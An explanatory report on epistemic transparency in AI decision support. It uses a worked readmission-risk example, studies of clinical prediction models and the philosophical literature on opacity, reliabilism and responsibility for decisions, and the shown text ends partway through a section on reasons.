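# Epistemic transparency in AI decision support: making the grounds of predictions available to users

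## What are the grounds of a prediction that supports a human decision?

A decision support system is software that gives a person a prediction or recommendation but leaves the decision to that person. Nurses, loan officers, recruiters and public officials work with such systems. The software usually takes some facts about a case and estimates how likely an outcome is, such as a patient returning to hospital or a borrower defaulting. The grounds of an estimate are whatever it is based on, and epistemic transparency is the degree to which a given user can access, understand and assess those grounds.

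A program supports a decision when a person uses its output to decide, as when a loan officer reads a risk score and then chooses whether to approve a loan. If the program rejects the application and no employee ever looks at it, the program has decided alone. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), medical software that supports decisions may inform or influence what a clinician decides, but its purpose is not to replace or direct the clinician's judgement. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM*, guidance on automated decision-making from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, defines a decision as solely automated when it has no meaningful human involvement.

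Organisations can move from decision support to automated decision-making without noticing. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the regulator found that many employers described their recruitment tools as decision support although people often had no meaningful part in the outcome. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reads the updated British guidance as requiring a person who has real authority, understands the basis of the output and can challenge or override it. On that reading, a recruiter who approves every ranking without reading it is part of an automated decision, even if the tool is described as decision support.

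The developer builds the system, the user makes a decision with its help, and the affected person is the one the decision is about. In a hospital, the user may be a nurse and the affected person a patient, while the developer is often another company. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 71% of the US hospitals they surveyed used predictive models inside their patient records software in 2024. Of those, 80% had models from the company that sells them the software, and half had models they had built themselves. A nurse with a question about a model's score may therefore have no colleague who can answer it.

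People affected by a decision may also ask for its grounds. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, imagine a bank customer who asks why the bank refused a loan and is told that the algorithm produced a "no". They argue that this may be a reason for the refusal, but that it gives no insight into how the result came about and amounts to an appeal to authority. The same answer would be of little use to the loan officer, who has to judge whether to accept the "no".

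### A tool that predicts readmission

An invented example can carry most of the ideas. A hospital has a tool that predicts whether a patient who is about to go home will be back in hospital within 30 days. It uses two facts. K is 1 if the patient has kidney disease and 0 if not; R is 1 if the patient was in hospital last month and 0 if not. The tool computes

risk in percent = 10 + 20K + 10R + 30KR

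and flags every patient whose risk is above 50. Only four results are possible.

| Kidney disease (K) | In hospital last month (R) | Risk | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10% | no |
| yes | no | 30% | no |
| no | yes | 20% | no |
| yes | yes | 70% | yes |

The patient in front of the nurse has kidney disease and was in hospital last month. The screen shows 70% and a flag, and the nurse has to decide whether to give this patient one of a limited number of home visits.

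The formula is a predictive model, a rule that turns facts about a new case into an estimate of something nobody knows yet. Developers usually fit the rule to records of past cases. Here the estimate is a probability. A risk of 70% means that of 100 patients who match this one in the facts the model uses, about 70 would come back. This patient will either come back or not, so a single outcome cannot show that the 70% was wrong.

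A model is well calibrated when its predicted risks agree with what happens across many patients. About 20 in 100 of the patients given a 20% risk of readmission return to hospital, and about 70 in 100 of those given a 70% risk. To check calibration, an analyst sorts past patients into groups with similar predicted risks and compares each group's average prediction with the share who returned. Po, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this for a readmission model at a hospital in Taiwan in *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge*. Over 21,081 hospital stays that ended in 2018, the average predicted risk was 21.8% and the actual readmission rate was 20.7%.

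Agreement on the average is a weak test by itself, since a model that gave every patient a 21% risk would pass it but wouldn't help a nurse with time for only a few visits choose which patients to see. Researchers therefore also report how well a model ranks patients. The usual measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who returned had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The Taiwanese model reached 0.816.

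The threshold, 50 in the example, is the risk above which the tool raises a flag. Someone has to choose it, because it does not follow from the prediction, and the choice depends on what a missed patient costs and what a needless intervention costs. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) cites an average of about $16,300 for a US readmission in 2020, against a few hundred dollars per patient for prevention. Suppose that a home visit costs $400 and prevents one in ten readmissions. For a patient with risk *p*, the expected saving is *p* × 0.1 × $16,300, which exceeds $400 once *p* is above about 25%. On money alone, the hospital should then flag the patients at 30% as well. A ward with too few nurses might still keep the threshold at 50, and Po and colleagues list nurse capacity among the things a hospital should weigh before using such a cutoff.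 A nurse who sees only the flag, and not the 70 behind it, cannot separate the forecast from the developer's or the hospital's view of these trade-offs.

### Three kinds of grounds

The patient's 70% rests on the facts in the record (the case evidence), the formula (the model's workings), and any testing that shows the formula's results can be trusted (the track record). This division is the report's own, and the field has no standard one. Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann (2021), in *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems*, drew on 222 papers and sorted what users can learn into knowledge of a single output, of the system's process, of how to interact with the system, and of its background, such as how its developers built it. The FDA's list of what a clinician needs to review a recommendation is closer to the three kinds used here. It covers the inputs and their quality, a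 plain description of the method, the data and test results behind it, and any missing or corrupted values for the patient.

We distinguish the three because each can fail while the other two are in order, and a nurse who checks only one will not find a fault in another.

#### Case evidence

The case evidence for the 70% consists of two entries, and the nurse can check both against the chart or ask the patient. If either entry is wrong, correcting it removes the flag. If the kidney diagnosis is a mistake, a code that someone entered to request a test and never removed, then K should be 0 and the risk is 20%. If last month's "stay" was an outpatient appointment, then R should be 0 and the risk is 30%.

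Errors can also make a patient's risk look too low. If the entry for last month is blank and the software treats a blank as a zero, a patient whose risk should be 70% appears at 30% and gets no flag. Such blanks are fairly common in real records. At the Taiwanese hospital, the field that seemed to record earlier readmissions was empty for 40,931 of 40,971 stays, and Po and colleagues left it out of their model.

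A list of inputs also lets the nurse see what information the model lacks. The Taiwanese model uses age band, sex, length of stay, broad diagnosis group and discharge destination. It doesn't include whether the patient understands the medication or has anyone at home to help, which a discharge nurse often knows. In the invented case, the nurse might know that the patient's daughter will be staying for the month. The formula doesn't account for this, so the nurse can reasonably consider it in addition to the 70%.

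The nurse can confirm that the patient has kidney disease and was in hospital last month, and still not know why those two facts lead to a prediction of 70%, or whether they should.

#### The model's workings

The formula shows how the inputs produce the score. Kidney disease adds 20 points for a patient with no recent hospital stay but 50 for one who was in hospital last month, because the last term applies only when a patient has both kidney disease and a recent stay. Thirty of this patient's 70 points come from that combination.

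A nurse who can see this can ask whether it makes sense. It might, because a recent stay may be a sign that the kidney disease is getting worse. But it might also be a quirk of the developers' data. Suppose many of the kidney patients in the old records came back within the month because they had an appointment for treatment. The 30 points would then reflect the hospital's scheduling, and the 70% could be an accurate forecast but would give no reason for a preventive home visit.

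Something close to this seems to have happened in Taiwan. One diagnosis label, for planned admissions and discharges, accounted for 62.5% of the model's total "importance", a measure of how much each input contributes to sorting the cases. Of the 2,411 stays with that label in the test year, 74% were followed by a return within 30 days. When Po and colleagues removed those stays and refitted the model, the AUC fell from 0.816 to 0.726. The hospital's data did not separate planned from unplanned returns, so we can't tell how many of the returns the model correctly predicted were planned. A discharge nurse who knew about the label would interpret a high score for such a patient quite differently.

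The nurse cannot determine from the workings whether K and R are true of this patient. A formula can also look sensible but contain wrong numbers. If the true effect of the combination were 5 points instead of 30, the patient's risk would be 45% and there would be no flag, but the nurse could not detect the error from the formula alone.

#### The track record

To judge a tool's prediction that a patient has a 70% chance of returning to hospital, a nurse needs to know how earlier predictions turned out. This includes how many of the patients given a 70% chance came back, which hospital the tool was tested in, and what the testers counted as coming back.

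The place where a model was tested matters a good deal. *Predictors of 30-day hospitalization in patients with worsening heart failure* took predictors from 366 patients in one hospital and applied them unchanged to 127 patients in another. The two hospitals had similar rates of 30-day admission, but the AUC fell from 0.73 to 0.65 and the calibration got worse. The size of the drop is uncertain with so few patients, but larger distortions occur. *Development and Validation of a Multivariable Prediction Model for Recurrent Osteoporotic Fractures* tried its model on a new group of patients and found that the high predicted risks were much too high and the low ones too low. If the readmission tool has been tested only in a big city hospital, a nurse in a rural one cannot assume that a prediction of 70% is accurate, since the correct figure there might be 50% or 80%.

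A model that performs well on average can also perform poorly for some patients within one hospital. The Taiwanese model had an AUC of 0.825 for patients going home but 0.539, barely better than chance, for patients going to a care facility. The readmission count can also be wrong. Po and colleagues first reported a readmission rate of 9.7%, then discovered during revision that it covered only days 15 to 30. The full 30-day rate was about 21%, which still excludes patients who went to a different hospital.

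Local testing is the obvious remedy, and many hospitals do some. Chang and colleagues found that, among US hospitals with predictive models in 2024, 82% had evaluated accuracy for at least some of their models and 71% for all or most. The survey did not cover whether the results reach nurses on the ward.

Even an excellent track record describes only groups of patients. If the tool is perfectly calibrated, 30 of every 100 patients scored at 70% will stay out of hospital, but the record doesn't show which 30. It also can't reveal the mistaken kidney code, because the published figures are averages over test patients, some of whom also had wrong entries.

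### When the formula is too large to show

The nurse can read the invented formula because it contains only four numbers: 10, 20, 10 and 30. A model's parameters are numbers like these, which a training procedure sets from past data. Real models have more parameters. Readmission models that adapt to different subgroups of patients often have hundreds of thousands, according to *Heterogeneous readmission prediction with hierarchical effect decomposition and regularization* (2026).

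Models like Comet are at the far end of the range. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes training Comet on the records of 118 million patients. The largest version has a billion parameters. Comet contains no readmission formula. Given a patient's history as a sequence of coded events, it generates the next event, then the one after that, to produce a simulated future. The software repeats this many times and calculates the risk from these futures; if 70 of 100 contained a readmission, the risk would be 70%. On 10,000 hospital discharges, Comet reached an AUC of 0.770, against 0.717 for the best model trained specifically for readmission. Epic, a large American vendor of records software, developed Comet and now calls it Curiosity on its *Comet* page. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered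 predictions and workflow automation* (2026) reports that twenty healthcare organisations are validating the model and that Epic plans to build it into its records software in March 2027.

Epic could in principle print the billion numbers, but reading them at one per second would take more than 31 years. The larger problem is that a single parameter in a large network has no meaning that a nurse could put into words, because its effect depends on the values of a great many others. The 20 in the small formula does have such a meaning, since it is what kidney disease adds for a patient with no recent stay. A table of every possible result would not help either, because it grows from four rows for two yes-or-no facts to more than a billion for thirty.

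Waxler and colleagues suggest that clinicians could study the simulated futures one by one. A nurse could then see what kind of events lead to the patient's return in the simulations, such as an infection in the second week, but not which facts in the record made those events likely. To identify those facts, developers mostly use separate procedures that compute an explanation after the prediction.

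Users can see the track record of a large model as well as that of a small one, since a developer can publish test results for a billion parameters as easily as for four. The evidence about a particular patient is harder to check when the model is large. Comet can take in up to 8,192 coded pieces of a patient's history at once, and many patients have more than that. A nurse can check two entries before the patient leaves, but not several thousand, and can't tell which of them mattered to the prediction without some view of the model's workings.

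## What does epistemic transparency mean?

Philosophers have discussed the nurse's problem mostly in connection with computer simulations, such as climate simulations. A simulation carries out too many calculations for any scientist to check them all, yet scientists draw conclusions from the result. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) gave the definition of epistemic opacity, the opposite of transparency, that most later writers start from. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at t. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

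By this definition, a system can be transparent to one person and opaque to another. The developer of the readmission tool knows the formula, the threshold and the test results, while the nurse may see only 70% and a flag. If the developer explains the formula, the tool becomes more transparent to the nurse. But the developer has never seen the chart, so of the two, only the nurse can find out that the kidney diagnosis is a mistake.

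Humphreys argues that simulations are essentially opaque to humans, because nobody can examine and justify every calculation. Comet, the model with a billion parameters, would be essentially opaque too if every parameter counts as relevant. Even when users could learn the relevant elements, they may not have time. A nurse with ten patients to discharge before noon, for example, can't spend an hour on one score. A post on the blog Crooked Timber (2026) restates Humphreys's idea to account for this, describing opacity as the decision-maker's inability to follow the steps in time. It suggests modelling opacity as a trade-off between the benefit of the output and the effort of checking it.

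### Which elements are relevant?

Humphreys says only that the answer depends on the kind of process. His example is a mathematical proof, where one reader may consider a step essential to the justification and another may find it too trivial to write down.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argues that this makes the definition problematic, because people can divide a computation into steps of any size. For example, if each future that Comet simulates counts as one step, a clinician could read through a hundred of them, and the process would not be very opaque. If each multiplication counts as a step, nobody could know them all, but it is doubtful that every multiplication is relevant. Beisbart also rejects the idea that the relevant elements are whichever ones the person cares about, since the system would then be transparent to a nurse simply because the nurse had no interest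 in the formula.

Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2022), in *Reasoning about algorithmic opacity*, give a more definite list. They call an algorithm opaque to a person who lacks a justification for its input, procedure or output. Someone who uses face recognition software may not know which images the developers trained it on, or what the layers of the network do. The software may also report that two photographs show different people when the user knows they show the same person. Each of these can happen without the others.

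This list is close to the division into case evidence, workings and track record, but it differs on the last item. Kubyshkina and Petrolo judge the output by whether it fits what the user already believes. A nurse might find a 70% risk believable for a kidney patient even if nobody had ever tested the tool.

### Knowing the steps and understanding the result

Beisbart's main objection is that Humphreys's definition is too narrow. He imagines a "super-scientist", Susan, who knows every relevant detail of a simulation's calculations and has checked them all. Susan knows that a variable was above 0.8 at one step and above 1 at the next, but she may not see that the first fact helps to explain the second. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if one calculation had gone wrong. She can therefore have all the knowledge Humphreys requires and still not understand why the simulation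 produced its result.

Beisbart therefore defines a method as opaque to the extent that average scientists find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Understanding, on this account, includes being able to work out how the outcome would change if its causes were slightly different, and how the causes would have to differ for the outcome to change. Both are easy with the readmission formula. Without last month's stay, the patient's risk would be 30%, and for the risk to be 20%, the patient would have to be free of kidney disease.

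Beisbart's example of a model that lacks epistemic transparency is a British climate model that projected a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Scientists know its equations and starting conditions, but they can't work out in their heads how the projection would change if the model treated clouds differently.

They could change the model and run it again, as climate scientists often do. Beisbart replies that this takes too much computing time, since even a low-resolution version needed about four hours of processor time per simulated month, and that repeated runs usually show the direction of an effect but not its exact size. The objection about computing time is weaker for decision support, because many tools can recalculate a risk almost instantly. A nurse could delete an entry and read the new score. But with thousands of entries in the record, there are far too many combinations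 to try, and the trials would not show whether the model's response to a deleted entry is medically sensible.

Beisbart's choice of average scientists also suits simulations better than hospitals. He reasons that whatever scientists find hard to understand, laypeople will too. But a formula that any statistician could explain may still be opaque to the nurse who has to act on it.

### Causes and degrees of opacity

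The remedy for opacity depends on its cause. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three causes: a company may keep its model secret, the user may lack the skill to read what the company discloses, or the model may be too large and complex for people to follow. The third arises because machine learning works by mathematical optimisation over a great many variables, which does not match "the demands of human-scale reasoning". A hospital can tackle secrecy in its contract with the vendor and make up for missing skills with training or a plain description, but neither measure would enable a nurse to understand a model with a billion parameters.

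Lack of skill and the limits of human reasoning are both limitations of the person. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning has other sources and would remain even if those limitations changed. The readmission data from Taiwan are a rough analogy, because they mixed planned and unplanned returns and even a brilliant analyst could not have separated the two from the records. The gap there was in the records, however, rather than in the computation. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (2023) makes a related practical point against Humphreys, that overcoming a person's limitations is not always the best way to deal with opacity. In the Taiwanese case, for example, better records would help, whereas more statistical training would not.

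Opacity can also be a matter of degree. Humphreys allowed for this in a footnote, and San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* develops the idea. A process can become less opaque to a person over time or be more opaque to one person than to another, and one process can be more opaque than another to the same person. Where opacity is essential, the person's nature sets a minimum level of opacity that learning cannot reduce.

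San Pedro's example of reducing opacity is a swinging pendulum. Its angle θ obeys the equation

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the pendulum's length. For large swings, he has a computer solve this numerically. For small swings, sin θ is almost the same as θ, and putting θ in its place gives an equation with a simple solution, θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t), where θ₀ is the starting angle. A student can follow that derivation from beginning to end. The two quantities differ by about half a percent at 10 degrees, but at 90 degrees θ is 57% larger than sin θ and the shortcut fails.

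San Pedro considers the objection that such shortcuts only move the opacity into the expert's knowledge, since someone has to know when a swing is small enough for the shortcut to work. Similarly, if a hospital replaced Comet with the four-number formula, the nurse could read the formula but would have to trust whoever decided that two facts about a patient were enough.

### Three forms of transparency in the readmission tool

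In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of skill as barriers to understanding and distinguishes three kinds of knowledge a skilled person might have of a complex system. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the rule that turns inputs into outputs. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the program's code carries out that rule. *Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data.

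Suppose the readmission tool gives a patient with kidney disease a 30% risk and no flag, but the nurse remembers that the patient was on the ward three weeks ago. A nurse who knows the formula has functional transparency and can work backwards from the prediction. Only K = 1 and R = 0 produce 30%, so the tool has missed the earlier stay, though the formula doesn't show why.

The fault may be in the code. Suppose the earlier stay lasted from 2 to 5 June and the patient is now going home on 28 June. If the programmer took "last month" to mean the previous calendar month, the software looks for a stay in May, finds none and sets R to 0. Finding this error requires structural transparency. Creel describes a real case in cosmology, where scientists ran the same model in two standard software packages, compared the results and discovered previously unknown coding errors.

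Alternatively, the code may be correct but the data late. If the record of the June stay had not reached the tool when it calculated the score, the blank would count as a zero. This problem would be visible in a log of the values used in that run, but not in the formula or the code. Creel's examples of failures at this level include cosmic rays that corrupt data from balloon-borne telescopes. She also includes how people collected the data as part of this level. Risk scores for reoffending often use earlier arrests, so they carry over any racial bias in who gets arrested.

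Creel argues that a person can have any one of these forms of transparency without the others. For example, engineers can trace every calculation in a run of a large neural network and still be unable to state the rule that the network has learned. They know the training procedure, but that is a different algorithm from the one that produces the predictions.

Creel's three forms of transparency do not include knowledge of a system's track record, though she agrees that past success matters when people evaluate the system.

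### The algorithm, the model and the user's situation

People call algorithms, models and whole systems transparent, often without saying to whom. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, separates these uses. An algorithm is a sequence of exactly defined steps, so at that level a computer might seem ideally transparent. But a model also represents something in the world, and a person may be able to follow its operations without knowing what they represent. Greif takes this distinction from Florian Boge, who separates opacity about how a model works from opacity about what it represents. Even the four-number formula can be opaque in the second way, since it does not show whether the 30 points for the combination reflect worsening disease or planned appointments.

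Greif attributes this problem partly to the versatility of computers, which can model very different things with the same few basic operations. He compares those operations to letters of the alphabet, which mean nothing individually, unlike a brush stroke in a painting, which may depict something on its own. A simpler model is easier to follow, but users may still need information from outside the model, such as how the hospital schedules treatment, to learn what it represents.

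Greif concludes that opacity concerns particular people dealing with particular processes in real situations. To establish that a tool is transparent, a developer therefore has to consider who will use it, what they know and what they have to decide, as well as examining the software.

### Related terms

A company that makes its code open source removes one form of secrecy, but most nurses cannot read code. A machine learning system's predictions also depend on its trained parameters and the patient's data, not just its code. Humphreys similarly writes that a program stored in a file becomes a simulation only when it runs.

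Disclosing that AI is in use gives people even less information. Nurses and patients may learn from a notice on the ward that software calculates a risk of readmission, but the notice doesn't give the grounds for any patient's score.

Interpretability concerns the form of the model. Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) describes two versions. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The readmission formula is simulatable, since anyone can add 10, 20, 10 and 30, but it is opaque to a nurse whose screen shows only the flag. Creel objects that working through one prediction is not enough to understand the whole model, because that case may follow an unusually simple path.

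A system is explainable if explanations of its predictions can be produced. For large models, this is usually done with a separate procedure. Creel discusses one such procedure, LIME, which might explain a diagnosis of flu by listing sneezing and headache. She counts this as a partial form of functional transparency because the doctor learns which factors mattered in that case. However, she points out that the original system does not reach its diagnosis in the way the list suggests. An explanation can also fail to help users because they don't see it or because they misunderstand it.

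Many authors use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. Both terms describe what a system makes possible, while epistemic transparency depends on what the user can do with the system. Transparency also differs from justification, since a nurse may see clearly that a score rests on a mistaken diagnosis.

### A working definition

From here on, epistemic transparency means the degree to which a given user can access, understand and assess the grounds of a prediction, including its track record. Epistemic opacity is the lack of it.

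A nurse can access the formula if it is available at the time of the decision. Understanding the formula includes being able to say how the 70% would change if the patient had not been in hospital last month. To assess it, the nurse must also be able to judge whether the 30 points for the combination are a good reason for a home visit.

A fact is relevant if knowing it could give the user good reason to rely more or less on the prediction. This definition avoids Beisbart's problem of the indifferent user, since a mistaken kidney code matters to the decision even if the nurse is not curious about it. The programming language normally does not matter to the decision.

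The definition leaves several disputes open. Some philosophers would not count the track record as part of transparency. Durán's *Beyond Transparency*, for example, presents computational reliabilism, which looks for justification outside the algorithm, as an alternative to transparency. There is also no agreed scale for degrees of transparency. The definition does not rank a nurse who can check both entries but not the formula against a developer who knows the formula but not the patient, though each lacks something important.

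It also does not settle whether any model is essentially opaque to people. That may depend on whether "people" means people working alone. Beisbart leaves open whether the one who understands should be a human or a human together with a machine. A nurse who can ask a second program about the score may understand more than a nurse who has only the score.

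## Does a user need the grounds, or is a record of reliability enough?

Suppose the nurse cannot see the readmission formula but knows that, over the past three years in this hospital, about 70 of every 100 patients with a score of 70% were readmitted within a month. Some philosophers think this record is enough to justify believing the score. Others think the nurse should also know why this patient scored 70%, because the score may rest on a mistake and someone has to answer for the decision.

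### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, accept that people cannot check every step of a large simulation, but argue that they do not need to. Their view, computational reliabilism, adapts a theory of justification that the philosopher Alvin Goldman published in 1979. According to Goldman, a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. He illustrates this with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine was luck. Durán and Formanek argue that a scientist who believes a result because a reliable simulation produced it is likewise justified, even if nobody has followed the calculation.

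They list four sources of support for calling a simulation reliable, one of which is verification and validation. Verification checks that the software correctly carries out the mathematical model, and validation compares its results with the world. For the readmission tool, a tester would verify that the software returns 70 when K and R are both 1, and validate it by comparing predicted risks with actual readmissions.

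Another source of evidence for reliability is robustness analysis, which compares models that scientists have built in different ways. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, while the other made far fewer distinctions among people in the same area. The epidemic peaked at nearly the same time in both, although it affected 5 to 10% more people in the simpler one. The similar timing suggests that the predicted peak date does not depend on one model's simplifications.

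The remaining sources are the techniques' record of success and failure and the knowledge of experts, who choose the assumptions and judge which results are plausible. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weak by itself because it can be idiosyncratic, but they give it more weight in climate science, where validation data are scarce.

In 2025, Durán extended the view to algorithms in general, including machine learning, and regrouped the sources into three types of "reliability indicator". These are the algorithm's technical performance, its use of established scientific knowledge, and its acceptance by the relevant community after testing and debate.

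Durán argues that good technical performance is not enough to justify believing a model's predictions. His example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It reached an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the network had apparently found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. For Durán, this still does not justify believing that a person is a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions that facial measurements do not include.

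Computational reliabilism therefore requires more than a high score, which makes it harder to separate from transparency. To reject the face classifier, a critic has to know that its only inputs were faces and how its developers chose the labels. This is information about the grounds of its predictions, though a critic doesn't need access to the network's inner calculations to have it.

It is also unclear how much the user has to know. In Goldman's version, the process only has to be reliable; the person need not know that it is. If two nurses in different hospitals had identical screens but only one had a reliable tool, only that nurse's belief in the score would be justified, and neither nurse could tell which position they were in. Durán and Formanek avoid this result by requiring anyone who calls a method reliable to give reasons for saying so. Those reasons must also come from reliable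 methods, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends.

### Accuracy in daily clinical practice

Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022) argue similarly in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They suggest that when a clinician in a busy intensive care unit receives an interpretation of a patient's data, knowing that it is accurate is usually enough to justify acting on it. If a system is more accurate than any other available tool, a doctor may use it even if the theory behind it turns out to be wrong.

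Doctors have long relied on treatments that work without knowing why. They prescribed aspirin before they knew its mechanism, and sailors ate citrus fruit to prevent scurvy before anyone knew why it helped. In 2019, the philosopher Alex London used such cases to argue that accuracy may often be enough for medical AI as well. Pierce and colleagues add a case in which doctors relied on a plausible explanation and may have harmed patients. Doctors used to give dopamine to prevent acute kidney injury because it increases urine production, but trials later associated it with more kidney injury and higher mortality.

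Véliz and colleagues, whom Pierce and colleagues cite, object that aspirin's mechanism stays the same while many algorithms change as they receive new data. Also, people design algorithms and could build them differently, whereas aspirin's mechanism is a fact of nature. A reliabilist can answer the point about change by asking developers to retest a system after every update. Testers would also have to repeat the tests in new places. Durán accepts that a system may be reliable only locally, and mentions Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local clinicians' best diagnosis. The disagreement does not prove that Watson was wrong, but its record in the United States could not settle whether it was reliable in those countries.

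Users also need to know exactly what a system predicts. Pierce and colleagues cite a review of models for predicting acute kidney injury that found 44 definitions of the condition. Most of the models left out urine output, the part of the standard definition that best predicts how patients fare. A doctor who reads that such a model is 90% accurate cannot decide how to act on a warning without knowing which definition the model uses.

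The case for relying on accuracy becomes stronger as systems become more accurate than their users. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports a study in *Science* that compared the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. A physician who had the system's advice but kept their own diagnosis at every disagreement would still be right on only 36% of the hard cases.

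### What an average leaves out

The same result means the system was wrong in 17 of every 100 hard cases, and the average does not show which ones. Pierce and colleagues concede that although accuracy justifies using a system for a whole group of patients, it cannot reveal the system's errors about an individual, which may have serious consequences.

A physician should override the system when their own diagnosis is more likely to be right *in that case*. Suppose a physician replaces ten of the system's diagnoses, chosen at random. About eight of the ten were right, but only about four of the replacements will be if the physician's usual accuracy of 36% holds. Now suppose the physician can see errors in the system's reasoning, such as a misread test result, and uses them to pick out ten diagnoses of which only two are right. Replacing those raises the number of correct diagnoses from two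 to about four. Seeing the grounds helps only if it enables the physician to tell which diagnoses to reject.

Reliabilists can reply that users need a more detailed record rather than an explanation. The readmission model from Taiwan did barely better than chance for patients going to a care facility, and a nurse could learn this from a table of results. But testers can't report results for every fault. They have no separate figure for patients with a mistaken kidney diagnosis, for instance. A nurse can find that mistake if the screen shows that the diagnosis affected the score.

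### Responsibility for the decision

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people often need an explanation of a recommendation before others can hold them morally responsible for acting on it. Their main premise is that people are directly responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing, under the relevant description. Someone who flips a light switch and, through an unforeseeable fault, electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for turning on the light but not directly responsible for the electrocution.

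In their central example, a hiring system recommends that Herbert, a human resources manager, reject April, a Black applicant. The system is biased against Black women, but it has official accreditation and Herbert has good reason to think it is fair. If he follows the recommendation, he knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her. The developers may not be to blame either, since they may have been unable to foresee the error or may have built the least biased system possible. In that case, nobody is responsible for the discrimination. If the screen showed that April's university, hobbies and postcode had counted heavily, Herbert might recognise that the university is historically Black and become suspicious.

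Baum and colleagues then suppose that Herbert reads the top ten applications himself and puts April among the best three, but the system does not. April has more relevant experience than most, excellent grades from Yale, a useful foreign language and a period of work abroad. These are good but inconclusive reasons to favour her. The system may be biased, or its ranking may reflect a pattern in which people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which without an explanation, and Baum and colleagues conclude that following either his own judgment or the system's would be arbitrary.

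An explanation would let Herbert find out why he and the system disagree. If the system has recorded less work experience than April's CV shows, he can check which is correct. If they have the same facts but the system treats her qualifications as a sign that she will leave, he can ask whether that is a good reason to reject her.

Baum and colleagues argue that such disagreements matter even if they are rare, because a system that only ever agrees with the user is pointless and its value lies in the cases where it could change the user's mind. In those cases, the user can't responsibly follow the system without an explanation.

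This understates how useful a track record is. Suppose Herbert is right about whether an applicant belongs in the top three 70% of the time, the system is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Only the system is right in 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of cases, and only Herbert is right in 0.1 × 0.7 = 7%. When they disagree, the system is therefore right 27 times out of 34, or about 79% of the time, so following it is not arbitrary. Herbert can also be more confident when they agree, because both are right in 63% of cases and both are wrong in 3%, which makes a shared answer right about 95% of the time.

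Baum and colleagues concede that a track record can settle some disagreements. But if Herbert and the system are both right 80% of the time, each is equally likely to be right when they disagree, so their track records can't settle the matter. Companies also rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed, so Herbert may have no good estimate of the system's reliability or his own.

Even if Herbert knows that the system has a 79% chance of being right, he cannot tell from this whether he is discriminating. He might be able to tell from a different kind of record. If tests showed that the system underrates Black women, he would have reason to doubt the recommendation without any explanation of April's score. He could also seek a second opinion. According to Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt (2024), in *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, Kempt and Nagel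 recommend that clinicians who disagree with an unexplained diagnosis consult another clinician. This gives a clinician in Herbert's position new reasons to consider, but it takes time and does not reveal what was wrong with the system's advice.

Baum and colleagues accept that extreme time pressure or very low stakes, as with film recommendations, may justify making a decision without an explanation.

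### Contesting a decision

A person affected by a decision may want to challenge it, and a general record of accuracy gives them little basis for doing so. If a bank tells a rejected customer only that its system is right 95% of the time, the customer can assert that their case is an error but has no specific claim to dispute. If the bank also says that its records show a missed payment in March, the customer can produce a receipt to show that the records are wrong.

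People don't necessarily need a full account of how a model works to contest a decision. Freyer and colleagues describe a proposal by Ploug and Holm that patients should be able to learn what data a diagnostic system used, what biases it may have, how well it performs and what part it played in the decision. Performance figures are part of the system's track record, but patients need the evidence used in their own case to dispute an error about themselves.

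### How the system got its answer, and why the answer is right

Baum and colleagues want the system's explanation to give the reasons for its recommendation, and they distinguish two senses of "reason". A motivating reason is a consideration that led to an action, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of it. Someone may eat spinach because they wrongly believe it is a good source of iron. The supposed iron content is their motivating reason, but it is not a normative reason because the belief is false.

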